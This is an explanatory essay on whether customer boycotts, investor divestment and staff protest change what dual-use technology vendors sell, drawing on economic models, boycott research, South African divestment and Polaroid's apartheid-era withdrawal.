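# Do customer defections change what dual-use technology vendors build and sell?

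## What counts as a customer defection, and what counts as a change in a vendor's behaviour?

Dual-use technology has ordinary civilian uses and also military, policing or repressive ones. For example, a camera network that finds stolen cars can also follow people to a protest. Researchers and campaigners disagree about whether the firms that sell this technology (vendors) change what they build and sell when customers leave in protest. They disagree because vendors sometimes drop a contract soon after an outcry but give another reason, while research on many firms suggests that customer anger has little effect on sales.

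Some of that research comes from retail. Danye Wang, an accounting researcher, and two co-authors tracked store visits and card spending at more than 500 firms from 2018 to 2020. According to the University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* (2026), bad press about a firm's social or environmental conduct often reduced its store visits by less than one a day, and visits almost always recovered within six weeks. Wang thinks investors, suppliers and regulators may have more power than consumers. Retail is an imperfect guide to dual-use vendors, though, because a vendor that depends on a few government contracts can lose much of its income when one client leaves.

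### The vendors and their buyers

Legal definitions of dual use differ on policing and repression, which many of the disputes are about. In *“Dual use” and other types of items subject to the EAR*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, defines a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as military, terrorism or weapons-of-mass-destruction ones. The European Union's definition also pairs civil with military purposes, but the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, mentions intelligence and law enforcement uses too. EU exporters also need authorisation for cyber-surveillance items likely to be used for internal repression.

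Even the EU category is narrow. Under the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items* (2024), a product must have been designed mainly for covert surveillance of people. This excludes cameras that only watch a crowd, though it might include a whole system that combines them with AI. An ordinary cloud service would be hard to include. The wider everyday sense suits the disputes better, because critics usually object to a particular client's use of a general product. The contested sale is the contract, client or feature that critics want the vendor to give up.

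Four kinds of vendor make such sales:

- Surveillance firms sell cameras, licence-plate readers and face recognition, largely to police forces and local governments, and also to businesses and householders.
- Spyware and interception firms sell tools for breaking into phones or tapping networks, and their buyers are governments. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre counted more than 80 purchasing countries in 2023, as reported in The Record's *More than 80 countries have purchased spyware, British cyber agency warns*. Its later figure, in SC Media's *UK intelligence warns of widespread commercial spyware access by governments*, is 100.
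- Cloud providers rent out computing power and storage to businesses of every kind and to armed forces. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of computer science students' job searches, lists Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet as suppliers to the US military, and Amazon and Alphabet as suppliers to Israel's.
- Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose models and sell access to individuals, companies and governments.

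### Private and public pressure

A customer defects when it cancels, declines to renew or stops using a product because it objects to the vendor's conduct. A city that drops its cameras to save money has not defected, and neither has one whose council condemns the vendor but renews the contract. The second city has used voice (staying and demanding change) instead of exit (leaving). Fortune (2026) counts at least 30 US cities that have cancelled contracts with the licence-plate-camera firm Flock Safety since the start of 2025, and some of these are clear defections. A customer can defect because the vendor allows too much or because it allows too little, as when the Pentagon dropped Anthropic over the company's limits on use.

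Client withdrawal is one of three private pressures on a company. Investors apply the other two when they sell their shares, or when they keep them and vote. The political economist David Baron coined the term "private politics" for conflicts that the parties try to settle without relying on lawmaking or the courts (Baron 2003, *Private Politics*). Activists at BP, for example, once put forward a resolution to phase out oil and gas production, which won 7 percent of the vote and a good deal of publicity (Baron 2003, *Going Head to Head*).

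Staff can petition, refuse work or resign. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) argues that AI engineers have unusual influence because their skills and freedom to move let them shape which systems get built. It also cites some evidence that workers at big AI companies have recently resisted military work less.

Public pressures are those applied through the state, and trade restrictions are the bluntest of them. The US Entity List names foreign companies, institutions and individuals to whom nobody may send specified US goods or technology without a licence. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016) explains that officials most commonly start from a presumption of denial when they review licence applications. BIS began the list in 1997 to keep goods out of weapons programmes. It later widened the grounds to cover conduct contrary to US national security or foreign policy,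 so the list can now include a foreign spyware maker. The list cannot include a US person, so it cannot be used against an American cloud provider.

Statutes bind every firm they cover, whether or not anyone has complained about it, while lawsuits target one firm at a time and can result in a payment, a court order or a settlement. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes over AI systems, including a copyright suit that Anthropic settled by paying compensation and agreeing to destroy pirated datasets.

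### Five degrees of change

"The company changed course" can refer to anything from a blog post to the sale of a subsidiary. The table orders the possibilities by how much the vendor gives up. All the examples are invented.

| Degree of change | What the vendor gives up | Invented illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A public statement | Nothing yet | A camera maker publishes a pledge on civil liberties and ships the same cameras. |
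| New terms of use | Certain uses, if it enforces the terms | A cloud provider forbids customers to store intercepted phone calls. |
| One contract ended | The income from one client | A spyware firm cuts off one country's police and keeps its other clients. |
| A product altered | A capability, for every buyer | A face-recognition firm removes the function that searches live crowds. |
| A market or product line abandoned | A whole line of business | An AI developer shuts its defence division and stops bidding for military work. |

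A statement ranks lowest because a firm can make one to avoid conceding. McDonnell and King, who study how companies respond to activists, call such messages prosocial claims. They distinguish these claims from concessions because a firm can dilute an accusation by advertising its good values, without refuting the charge or even acknowledging that the movement exists.

The middle of the ranking is less certain. If a cloud provider banned some use and enforced the ban against all its customers, that would matter more than the loss of one tiny contract. New terms still rank below an ended contract because a vendor can leave them unenforced and outsiders will rarely be able to tell, whereas a client knows when it has lost its service.

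The scale also measures only what the vendor does, and a large change may do nothing for the people harmed. Pi and colleagues sort outcomes differently, by whether relief reached individuals, altered the system, reformed wider policy or amounted to very little, and they found that these levels do not occur in a set order. The chatbot company Character.AI restricted minors' access to its chats after press scrutiny and regulatory pressure, but none of the families' lawsuits had been resolved by then, so those who sued had no remedy yet.

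### Four checks on cause

A change that comes after a protest may have little to do with it. It helps to check whether the change came soon after the pressure, what other causes were present, whether the change lasted, and whether a rival took over the work.

Timing a vendor's response requires two dates, one for the announcement and one for the change itself. Greenpeace launched a boycott of Coca-Cola in the summer of 2000 over the greenhouse gases in its drinks machines. According to Baron, the company gave way under growing public pressure, but it gave itself until the 2004 Olympics to remove the gases. Speed also depends on how easily the target can do something else, so a quick change may show only that the change was easy. In four of the disputes that Pi and colleagues examined, including the one over the algorithm that set British school-leavers' exam grades in 2020, the harm was clear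 and an easy alternative was available, and all four ended within the year.

Other causes are nearly always present. In February 2026 the French technology company Capgemini announced that it would divest a US subsidiary with an immigration-surveillance contract worth up to $365 million. IBTimes UK (2026) cited this as evidence that organised consumer action works, but the pressure it described came from the French finance minister, who wanted the arrangement explained, and from union workers with petitions. The sale belongs at the top of the scale, but the case that consumers caused it is weak, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much the minister and the unions each contributed.

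Private and public pressure are hard to separate even in theory. Egorov and Harstad's game-theoretic model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* shows that when a regulator is added, the firm restrains itself to head off a law, and activists boycott it to make a law more likely. A concession that looks like a victory for boycotters may therefore be an attempt to prevent a law.

It takes years to establish whether a change lasts. Pi and colleagues found that wins were often partial or reversible, and that institutions used delay as a tactic. Idaho, for example, settled a suit over its Medicaid budgeting formula in 2017 and had still not fully carried out the settlement by 2026. A vendor can also make later concessions harder to win. Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government, Project Nimbus, bars the company from withdrawing its services, which made the kind of staff protest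 that had earlier ended its Project Maven work for the Pentagon less effective.

The remaining check is for substitution, where a rival supplies what the first vendor stops supplying and the use continues. Spyware is the obvious worry. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation*, reports an Atlantic Council count of more than 500 entities in over 40 countries. They include brokers and resellers who have arranged sales that regional export controls would otherwise have stopped. So substitution can defeat a trade restriction as well as a boycott.

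A case can fail these checks in different ways. Bad timing or a strong rival cause undermines the claim that the pressure changed the vendor's behaviour. Substitution doesn't undermine that claim, because the vendor did change, but the people under surveillance may notice no difference.

### Why a firm's own explanation is weak evidence

A vendor's own explanation of why it changed may be misleading. The firm has reasons to hide a concession, chiefly that admitting one may invite another campaign. It may also have reasons to invent one, if it wants credit for a decision it made on cost grounds.

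Public explanations can settle little about why a vendor changed course, as the case of Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera maker, shows. In February 2026 Ring cancelled a planned link with Flock Safety, days after a Super Bowl advertisement for another Ring feature had set off a backlash about surveillance. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *Amazon’s Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026), Ring blamed the "time and resources" the work would need and did not mention the advertisement. Senator Markey's office (2026) pointed instead to his years of oversight and the public backlash. Both parties had an interest in the version they gave. The timing supports the senator's account, but the integration had never launched, so Ring gave up little by dropping it, and an unfinished project that was running over budget is the kind a firm would drop at an awkward moment.

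Company insiders are occasionally candid about losing customers. An aide to BP's chief executive told Baron's readers, in effect, that petrol prices hardly differ, so drivers might leave a company with a bad name for its competitors. Remarks like that deserve more weight than a press release because they are less flattering to the firm. Internal emails, court filings and the dates of board decisions would be better evidence, but they seldom become public. Pi and colleagues worked from public sources and warn that they could not see what institutions did internally.

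### Why famous cases overstate success

Baron suspected that the boycotts people remember are generally the ones that worked, and that a full record of attempts would probably show that most failed. Remembered cases also mislead about causes, for a reason that the political scientist Barbara Geddes explained with an example from economics.

Scholars trying to explain why some developing countries grew so fast had mostly studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments tightly controlled labour, and several scholars concluded that repressing workers helps growth. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Within East Asia, more repressive countries tended to grow faster, and repression statistically accounted for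 56 percent of the variation in growth. Across the developing world, the figure was 7 percent and the slope was slightly negative. Slow-growing countries, which earlier studies had mostly left out, repressed their workers just as often.

The same problem arises when asking whether press coverage leads vendors to make concessions. Every famous case of a vendor backing down had press coverage, because the case would not be famous without it. Judging whether the coverage had any effect requires comparing these cases with protests that were just as visible but failed. Even careful samples have some of this problem. According to civilresistance.info's *Brayden King*, King found that US boycotts succeed more often when they attract considerable media attention, but he drew his cases from newspaper reports between 1990 and 2005, so his comparison excluded boycotts that received no newspaper coverage.

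Collections of cases can also understate the effect of boycotts. Baron compares boycotts to the US president's veto, which matters far more than the small number of vetoed bills suggests, because Congress writes its bills with the veto in mind. Similarly, many firms adopt policies early to avoid becoming a target. If a vendor quietly declines a contract for fear of a scandal, there is no protest or headline, so no collection of cases will include it. Relying on famous cases probably still overstates the effect of boycotts on balance, but the size of the error is unknown.

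Geddes allows only one use for cases selected by their outcome, which is to help explain the differences among them. Cases where the company refused are therefore as valuable as those where it gave in. Baron gives a good pair of examples. In 1995 German drivers boycotted Shell over its plan to sink an oil-storage platform at sea, sales fell by 20 to 30 percent, and the company abandoned the plan. In 1982 Jesse Jackson threatened the brewer Anheuser-Busch with a national boycott over its dealings with black-owned businesses. Beer drinkers could have switched brands as easily as drivers could switch petrol stations, but the brewer sent an executive to the cities where Jackson was speaking to publicise its minority-employment record, and Jackson backed down.

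## Why would losing customers, investors or staff change what a firm sells?

Companies rarely publish the calculations behind a decision to give up a client, so the case for or against defection rests partly on theory. Much of that theory starts with the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which examined how organisations recover from decline and gave the terms "exit" and "voice" their present meaning. When customers leave (exit), income falls and managers look for the reason. Customers who stay and complain (voice) tell managers the reason directly, and managers take them more seriously if they think they might leave.

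Exit can also weaken voice, because the customers who care most, and would have complained loudest, tend to leave first. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which gave poor service even though trucks competed with it for freight. The most dissatisfied shippers moved to trucks and public money covered the railway's losses, so its managers had little reason to improve.

A camera vendor could end up in a similar position. Suppose 20 of its 100 client cities want strict limits on data sharing, and all 20 leave. The vendor can then drop those limits more easily, because none of the remaining 80 cities wants them.

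Hirschman at first thought that exit took customers almost no effort and that voice usually took a lot. In a later essay, also called *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, he described situations in which he had underrated voice, including some where the effort of taking part becomes a benefit. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) presents a model in which voice is more likely in concentrated markets, and tests it on tweets to major US airlines. For example, a passenger with only one convenient airline may find it easier to complain than to switch.

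### When giving in pays

A vendor that cares only about profit should drop a contested sale when keeping it costs more than it brings in:

(customers who leave × yearly margin on each × years they stay away) + added hiring costs + added financing costs > profit from the contested sale

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200,000 subscribers leave a software company over a military contract worth $40 million in profit. If the company earned a margin of $120 a year on each subscriber (what they paid minus the cost of serving them), it loses $24 million a year. A six-month boycott would cost it $12 million, less than the contract earns, but a two-year boycott would cost $48 million, more than the contract earns. The break-even point is 20 months, and managers have to guess whether customers will stay away longer than that while the protest is still in the news.

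Staff resignations can bring the break-even point forward. If 100 engineers also resign and each costs $100,000 to replace, the company loses another $10 million and breaks even after 15 months.

Three complications affect this rule in practice. One is that the company should count only the customers whom a concession would keep or bring back. If 50,000 of the 200,000 have permanently switched to a competitor, conceding is worth $18 million a year instead of $24 million, and the break-even point rises to nearly 27 months. A boycott that drives customers away permanently can therefore give the company less reason to concede.

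The number of customers who leave may be a poor guide to how much money a firm loses. A free chatbot user may cost more to serve than she brings in, which makes it harder to judge the ChatGPT boycott by counting deleted accounts.

Conceding may also lead the client to cancel other contracts, or activists to return with further demands. A vendor that expects either should add the expected loss to the value of keeping the sale. Managers' own convictions can shift the decision either way, and outsiders can't quantify them.

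### How much of the use a withdrawal prevents

The concession rule predicts what the vendor will do, but the effect on the people under surveillance also depends on how much of the withdrawn technology rivals replace. If a firm removes 1,000 cameras from a city and a competitor installs 800, the city has only 200 fewer cameras.

A delay in replacing the vendor prevents more use. Suppose the contract had five years to run, or 5,000 camera-years, and the competitor needs a year to install its 800 cameras. The competitor then supplies 3,200 camera-years, so the withdrawal prevents 36 percent of the use. A less effective replacement would raise the figure further. A vendor whose product few others can match can therefore achieve much more by withdrawing than a reseller of ordinary cameras can.

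Customers can leave easily when they can find a close equivalent, which may help a protest win a concession. But the concession may prevent very little if the contested client can switch just as easily. The protesters and the client may be buying in different markets, though. Millions of people can switch email providers in an afternoon, while an army that has moved its records into one company's cloud may need years to switch.

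### Selling shares or voting them

Investors face a simple form of Hirschman's choice, because they can sell their shares or vote them. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) models both options, using pollution as the example. Each firm is dirty or clean. A dirty firm does harm *h* to the world and can avoid it by paying a fixed cost *d*, so cleaning up benefits society when *h* is larger than *d*. The harm to any one person is too small to make a selfish person act. But some people give other people's welfare a weight λ, which ranges from 0 for the purely selfish to 1 for someone who values a stranger's dollar as highly as her own.

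In the voting case, shareholders own tiny slices of many firms and hold a binding vote on whether each should be clean. A clean-up costs each voter almost nothing, only her slice of *d*, while she values the net benefit to society at λ(*h* − *d*). Even a very small λ is therefore enough to make her vote for it. If most shareholders care at all about others, the votes produce the best outcome for society.

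Broccardo and colleagues illustrate this with DuPont's 1984 decision to release the toxic chemical PFOA into the Ohio River instead of incinerating it. Incineration would have cost about $19 million, and the pollution cost society about $350 million. An investor with a diversified portfolio of $500,000 at today's prices would have lost 19 cents by voting for incineration. The Bronfman family, which owned about a fifth of DuPont, would have lost $3.8 million, though Broccardo and colleagues have no evidence that the family took part in the decision. In this model, large shareholders are less likely than small ones to vote for the public interest because they have more to lose.

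Selling shares works less well than voting because indifferent investors buy what concerned investors sell. If 10 percent of investors refuse to hold dirty firms, fewer than 10 percent of firms clean up. Sellers also give up some return, so only people who care a great deal will take part. With DuPont's figures, investors sell only if they would give up $1 to bring others about $25 of benefit. The same equations describe consumer boycotts, with shoppers in place of investors. Selling or boycotting can also leave society worse off, since a committed group may force a clean-up that costs more than the harm it prevents. These methods do better than voting only when most shareholders are entirely selfish, because then every vote to clean up fails.

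The result depends heavily on shareholder votes being binding, but in the United States most shareholder resolutions on social questions are only advisory, and founders can issue themselves shares with extra votes. A hostile bidder can also undo a vote by buying the company and resuming the old practice, although Broccardo and colleagues note that recent court decisions have made such takeovers harder. The assumption that everyone agrees on the harm, *h*, is just as doubtful for dual-use technology. Two shareholders who care equally about strangers may disagree about whether a licence-plate camera does more harm than good.

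Broccardo and colleagues make a stronger reply themselves. Their model takes people's values as fixed, but a campaign may change them. A shareholder vote makes the news at most twice, when the company announces it and when the votes are counted, whereas a boycott can make the news each time someone prominent joins. They cite King's finding that boycotts succeed mostly by damaging a company's reputation in the media and seldom by cutting sales. They still prefer voice, because publicity can help a determined minority win a bad cause as easily as a good one. That is a reasonable worry about whether exit serves society, but it implies that exit can move a firm. Many vendors in these disputes are also private companies, whose critics have no shares to vote.

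### Why selling shares barely affects the cost of money

Divestment is supposed to hurt a company by making it more expensive to raise money. If enough investors sell, the share price falls, new investors expect a higher return, and the company abandons projects that no longer look profitable. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculated the size of this effect from the share of capital that socially conscious investors hold, the share of firms they avoid, and how closely the prices of avoided and acceptable firms move together.

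Socially conscious investors hold less than 2 percent of US stock market wealth and avoid about a quarter of firms. The avoided firms' share prices move almost in step with the rest, so an ordinary investor can hold a few more of those shares without much extra risk. Van Binsbergen told Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton business school's magazine, that some investors will do this "for almost no inducement". The calculated effect on the cost of capital is 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 of a percentage point, which is $440,000 a year on $10 billion of capital. The imaginary software company above was losing $24 million a year from its subscribers, so the financing term in the concession rule would barely affect the result. According to Berk and van Binsbergen, socially conscious investors would need to hold more than 80 percent of the market to make a significant difference.

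Selling shares also has the drawback Hirschman described. Shareholders who sell on principle probably care more about the issue than the buyers do, so the company is left with owners less likely to object.

The best objection is that the calculation describes large listed companies whose shares are easy to swap for others. A start-up or a spyware maker may depend on a handful of funds and banks, and may find no replacement if two of them withdraw. Broccardo and colleagues cite a literature review that found little or no lasting effect on the prices of listed shares, but some effect on valuations and borrowing costs in other kinds of investment. Even for listed firms, some economists estimate a larger effect than Berk and van Binsbergen do.

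Berk and van Binsbergen would answer that refusing to fund a profitable project rarely stops it, because other investors step in. They recommend buying shares to gain votes, or paying for worthwhile projects that would otherwise lose money. Their answer is persuasive for a listed cloud provider, but less so for a firm that most lenders already consider disreputable, because other investors may not step in.

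### Why staff may have more influence than customers

Broccardo and colleagues expect a labour boycott to work better than a consumer boycott when the firm needs highly qualified people who are hard to replace. They add that if enough workers refuse to join a dirty firm that is a dominant employer, it may clean up to regain access to all of them, and the workers who refused need not accept lower pay.

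AI researchers seemed to fit this description well when Belfield (2020) examined their campaigns in *Activism by the AI Community*. He traced the campaigns' success to a shared culture and strong demand for a small supply of talent. Specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year at the time. Companies also need staff to maintain their products continuously, so they cannot easily wait for a dispute to end.

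Academics used the same kind of power from outside. In April 2018, 50 of them pledged to stop all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean university, because one of its centres was working with the arms company Hanwha Systems and they feared the centre would develop autonomous weapons. KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons. On the scale of concessions, this was a public statement, and the boycotters gave up little to get it.

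Staff have less leverage if machine learning skills stop being scarce. Belfield expected the community's credibility to hold up but allowed that online courses and easier tools could widen access to machine learning. Resignations also have the drawback Hirschman described, because if the engineers who object most leave, fewer people will sign the next petition.

### Campaigns in the shadow of a law

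The concession rule doesn't account for the threat of legislation. Economists who study private politics have worked out how that threat interacts with a boycott, and their results are less intuitive than the earlier ones.

Baron argued in *Self‐Regulation and the Market for Activism* that the threat of a campaign is enough to restrain many firms, even when they know activists will probably not target them. Other firms are too hard to influence and simply maximise profit.

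Egorov and Harstad start with a firm and a regulator. Both prefer self-regulation to a law, which costs more to administer and obey. But the firm would rather do nothing, so it will restrain itself only if a law seems likely, and the regulator will hold off only if the firm seems likely to act. Either side could exploit a fixed plan by the other, so each acts at an unpredictable time.

Suppose, using invented figures, that self-restraint would cost a vendor $2 million a year and a law would cost it $1 million more. The regulator values the restraint at $3 million a year and would spend $1 million a year enforcing a law. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the model predicts that the vendor will self-regulate and the regulator will legislate at a rate of 10 percent a year each. On average, one of them acts after five years, and half the time it is the regulator. If the vendor had no credible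 way to restrain itself, the regulator would legislate at once. The possibility of voluntary restraint therefore delays any restraint by an average of five years, which benefits the vendor and hurts the activists.

Adding a boycott whose burden on the activists is a fifth of the value they place on restraint leaves the yearly rate of self-regulation at 10 percent but raises the rate of legislating to 15 percent. In this model, activists keep up a burdensome boycott only if it brings restraint closer, and it does so by making the regulator act sooner. Egorov and Harstad give the campaign against Nestlé's marketing of infant formula as an example. Years of boycotts produced no credible voluntary change, but governments intervened, and India effectively banned the promotions in 2003.

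Activism can also speed up legislation in another way. Egorov and Harstad cite a model by Thomas Lyon and Stephen Salant in which activists force one company to clean up, and the company then lobbies for a law that imposes the same costs on its competitors. This could be the most useful effect of boycotting a dual-use vendor, because a law that covers every supplier also makes it harder for buyers to get the same product elsewhere.

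Activism and legislation can also crowd each other out. Egorov and Harstad expect boycotts to start less often and end sooner when there is an active regulator. The regulator legislates less in equilibria where activists boycott more.

The model behind these conclusions assumes that self-regulation is permanent, which fits dual-use vendors poorly because a vendor can quickly rewrite its terms of use. A regulator that knows this has less reason to wait for a voluntary promise. If the regulator doesn't know it, the vendor can make a promise and withdraw it after the bill fails.

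### Where defection should work

The models and the concession rule together lead to predictions that the cases can confirm or contradict.

- Customers should have more effect where they can switch easily. Egorov and Harstad (2018), in *Boycotts are more likely to be effective in industries which are highly competitive*, contrast Shell, whose petrol was much like anyone else's, with Nestlé, which dominated its markets. They add that thin margins make a boycott harder to survive. The concession rule partly disagrees, since a customer with a thin margin is cheaper to lose, so margins could matter in either direction.
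- The contested sale should be small beside the business at risk. A consumer software company with one police contract has a lot to lose by keeping it. A spyware firm that sells only to governments has no ordinary customers to offend, and should give in only to its investors, its suppliers or the state.
- A few large clients who sign long contracts elsewhere should count for more than a crowd who may return within months. They should press their demands before they go, since a vendor gains nothing by conceding to a client who will not come back.
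- Companies with a well-known name should be more exposed. Baron advises activists to ask whether a firm has an image they can exploit, and Belfield makes a similar point about technology companies that sell to the public.
- Staff should succeed when they are scarce and can find comparable work without the contested client. If every large employer in the field sells to that client, resigning costs the firm less and gains the objector little.
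- Investors who sell should have little effect on large listed vendors. They may matter a good deal to a private firm with few backers.
- A withdrawal should reduce the harmful use only where rivals are few, slow or unwilling. Where several firms could take over the contract within weeks, even a complete concession should leave the client with much the same capability.
- Voluntary limits should appear when legislation looks likely and weaken once it no longer does. A limit that survives after the threat of a law has passed would be evidence that customers, staff or the managers' own convictions were holding it in place.

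## How often have boycotts and divestment worked in other industries?

The psychologist Monroe Friedman surveyed US consumer boycotts from 1970 to 1980, and later writers usually cite him as finding that 24 of 90, or 27 percent, got all or part of what they wanted. Because the figure includes partial successes, it doesn't show how many firms gave up the disputed practice altogether.

Boycott counts that rely on newspapers can include boycotts that never happened. Garrett (1987), in *Strategic Guidelines for Responding to Consumer Boycotts*, searched 16 newspaper and periodical indexes and found 38 consumer boycotts active in North America between 1981 and 1984. He could not trace the organisers of five. In three other cases, both the company and the supposed boycott leaders told him that the press reports were wrong. Excluding these eight cases left 30 boycotts.

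Garrett interviewed managers at 23 of the target companies and leaders of 24 of the boycotts. He asked the companies whether they had made any of the changes demanded but published no tally of the answers. One manager advised companies in the wrong to "beat a hasty retreat". Managers who thought the complaint was unfair preferred to explain their side to journalists and keep distributors and advertisers loyal.

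Boycott leaders often told Garrett that they had called a boycott only because the company wouldn't listen. His sample therefore excludes companies that give in to a letter and those that change early to avoid becoming a target.

### Which companies concede

Organisational sociologist Brayden King studied why some companies give in to boycotts and others don't. His 2008 paper, *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, counts a boycott as influential when the company concedes to its demands, whether or not sales fell. He found that heavy media attention helped boycotts most when the company's sales or reputation had already been declining.

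This complicates the prediction that well-known companies are the most exposed. A famous company with growing sales and an intact reputation may be able to withstand a campaign that would force a struggling competitor to concede.

Publicity seems to matter more to boycotts than it once did. Friedman's *Consumer Boycotts* describes a shift from cutting a company's sales to getting criticism of it into the news. According to the Kellogg School of Management, King draws the same contrast with the civil rights era, when boycotts worked by directly reducing profits. King (2011) found that disruption in the market had only a marginal effect on later media coverage, while continuing coverage made the disruption worse.

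But King has also suggested that boycotted companies might now do better to "wait it out", because activists on both left and right target so many companies that each boycott may soon drop out of the news, according to Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research.

Large sales losses don't guarantee a concession. Americans boycotted French wine in 2003 because France opposed the invasion of Iraq. The economists Chavis and Leslie used weekly checkout data from supermarkets and other large shops to estimate that sales fell by 26 percent at the peak and by 13 percent on average over six months, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Would Boycotting BP Do Any Good?*. That is a much larger loss than Wang and her co-authors found at retailers with bad press. France did not change its position on the war, and the winemakers had no power to change it.

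Online boycotts are easier to start, but Li, Alarcon and colleagues (2018), in *Out of Site*, reviewed research on those started by individuals and reported that they rarely cause economic harm to the target. The review treats #deleteUber as an outlier. That campaign began when a Twitter user drew attention to an Uber promotion during a taxi strike over US immigration policy. Uber apologised and set aside money for drivers affected by the policy. Most tallies count this as a success, although an apology and a fund cost the company much less than giving up a line of business would.

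### South African divestment and share prices

The campaign against apartheid is the best-known test of whether investors can change companies by selling shares. About 150 educational institutions had divested by the end of the 1980s, according to NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?*. They wanted to weaken South Africa's government by making American companies leave the country.

Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, measured the effect of the campaign against apartheid South Africa by tracking share prices when news broke of legislative pressure, shareholder pressure or a company's voluntary withdrawal. If the news was bad for a company, its shares should have done worse than the overall market's movements predicted. They found little discernible effect on banks and companies with South African operations, or on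 South Africa's own financial markets.

Their main explanation is that these companies did very little business in South Africa. They also suggest that the boycott mostly moved shares and operations from socially responsible owners to indifferent ones, as the models of divestment predict. In a 2014 lecture at the University of California, Los Angeles, Welch still argued that divestment has little financial effect and said that activists should look for other methods (Liu, 2014, *Professor gives lecture on limited fiscal impact of divestment*).

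The result is harder to interpret because the South African operations were small. If they made up 1 percent of a company's value, losing them entirely would lower its share price by 1 percent, and an ordinary day's trading could hide a fall of that size. The study is therefore good evidence that the campaign did not hurt the parent companies much, but weaker evidence about whether it put pressure on their South African business. A company with so little at stake could also leave cheaply, so even a modest nuisance at home might have been enough to make leaving worthwhile. The lack of any effect on South Africa's own markets is harder to dismiss, because a serious economic threat to the country should have appeared there.

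Defenders of divestment reply that share prices are the wrong measure, and that the campaign worked by making business with the apartheid government shameful and then making sanctions politically possible. The order of events fits this account. Campuses and city governments divested through the first half of the 1980s, and in October 1986 Congress overrode President Reagan's veto to impose sanctions.

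Kodak announced its withdrawal the following month, becoming the fifth major US corporation to leave in three months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kodak to Leave S. Africa, Stop Selling Products There*. But the company blamed South Africa's weak economy as well as apartheid. The campaigner Timothy Smith pointed out that other departing companies still planned to sell their products there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kodak to Pull Out of S. Africa, Cut Off Sales*. A count of companies that "left" would therefore overstate the drop in supply.

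The reply is persuasive up to a point. Teoh and her co-authors undermine the claim that selling shares hurt companies financially, but share prices can't show whether the campaign helped to pass a law. We can't observe what would have happened in the 1980s without the campaign, so the case that it worked politically rests on the sequence of events and on what the participants said about their motives.

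### Polaroid's seven-year withdrawal

Polaroid, which made instant cameras, left South Africa nine years before Kodak, after its own staff started a dispute over the company's ID-2 system. The system, launched in 1966, photographed a person and a sheet of personal details and joined the two pictures in a laminated card that was hard to forge. It could make cards for 200 people an hour. It had many civilian uses. By 1968, 325 American colleges were using it, and several US states made driving licences with it. In South Africa, the government forced black people to carry passbooks, identity documents with photographs that officials used to control where the holders could live and work.

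In 1970 Caroline Hunter, a chemist at Polaroid, and Ken Williams, a photographer there, saw a sample identity card on a company noticeboard. Jones, a scholar of Black photography, writes that the card showed a colleague's face beside an African name and a reference to South African mines. Neither had known that Polaroid did business in South Africa. They founded the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement and began handing out leaflets on 5 October. They demanded that the company leave South Africa completely, publicly state its position on apartheid, and give its South African profits to liberation movements.

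Polaroid first replied that it had not sold identification equipment to the government for use in the apartheid programme, though it had sold some to the army and air force. More than 200 people, mostly employees, then rallied in protest. About two weeks later, senior vice-president Arthur Barnes announced that the company would stop selling any product, including film, that might be used to make the passbooks. He added that two representatives were on their way to stop ID-2 sales to South African industry and the military, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Polaroid Stops Selling Its Film Products To South Africa* (1970).

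Polaroid had moved from denial to a sales ban in under three weeks, but it refused to leave South Africa. Its founder, Edwin Land, feared that if it left, "we would soon have a series of new demands." *Polaroid in Südafrika* (Jelonnek, 2019) takes the remark from a 1971 magazine article. It is a rare record of an executive weighing the risk of encouraging more activism. The workers called for a worldwide boycott on 27 October.

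Polaroid responded with an "experiment", which it advertised in major newspapers in January 1971. Facing History & Ourselves' *What Is Ethical?* reproduces much of the advertisement. Polaroid would keep doing business in South Africa for the time being, but its distributor there, Frank & Hirsch, would stop selling to the government, raise its black employees' pay and train them for better jobs. Polaroid would also put part of its South African profits into black education.

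Hunter and Williams testified against Polaroid at the United Nations on 3 February. A week later, the company removed Hunter for her part in what it called "a deliberate campaign calculated to damage the well-being of a company". Edgerly's *Polaroid Officials Suspend Blacks Leading Boycott* quotes this from the company's letter and reports a suspension, but later accounts say the company fired her. Williams had already left, and the two sides disagreed about whether he had resigned.

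It is still unclear how much Polaroid's equipment contributed to the pass system. In 1971 a group of Polaroid employees who defended the company wrote that it had sold 65 ID-2 systems in South Africa, 52 to private firms and 13 to the military. They denied that anyone had ever used the ID-2 for passbooks but acknowledged that about 10 percent of passbook photographs were on Polaroid film, taken with other cameras. Jelonnek searched for a passbook in the ID-2 format and found none. Film was more important to the pass system than the ID-2 and harder to control. Thomas Wyman, another senior vice-president, admitted to a congressional subcommittee in 1971 that ID-2 owners might obtain film indirectly even if Polaroid refused to sell it to the government.

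The workers' movement faded after the dismissals. In 1977 Robert Lenzner, a reporter at the Boston Globe, revealed that Frank & Hirsch had been selling to the South African government in breach of Polaroid's policy. Management denied knowing about the sales. On 21 November Polaroid cut all business ties with South Africa, becoming the first major American company to leave for political reasons, according to GBH's *Robert Lenzner uncovers the Polaroid scandal in South Africa*.

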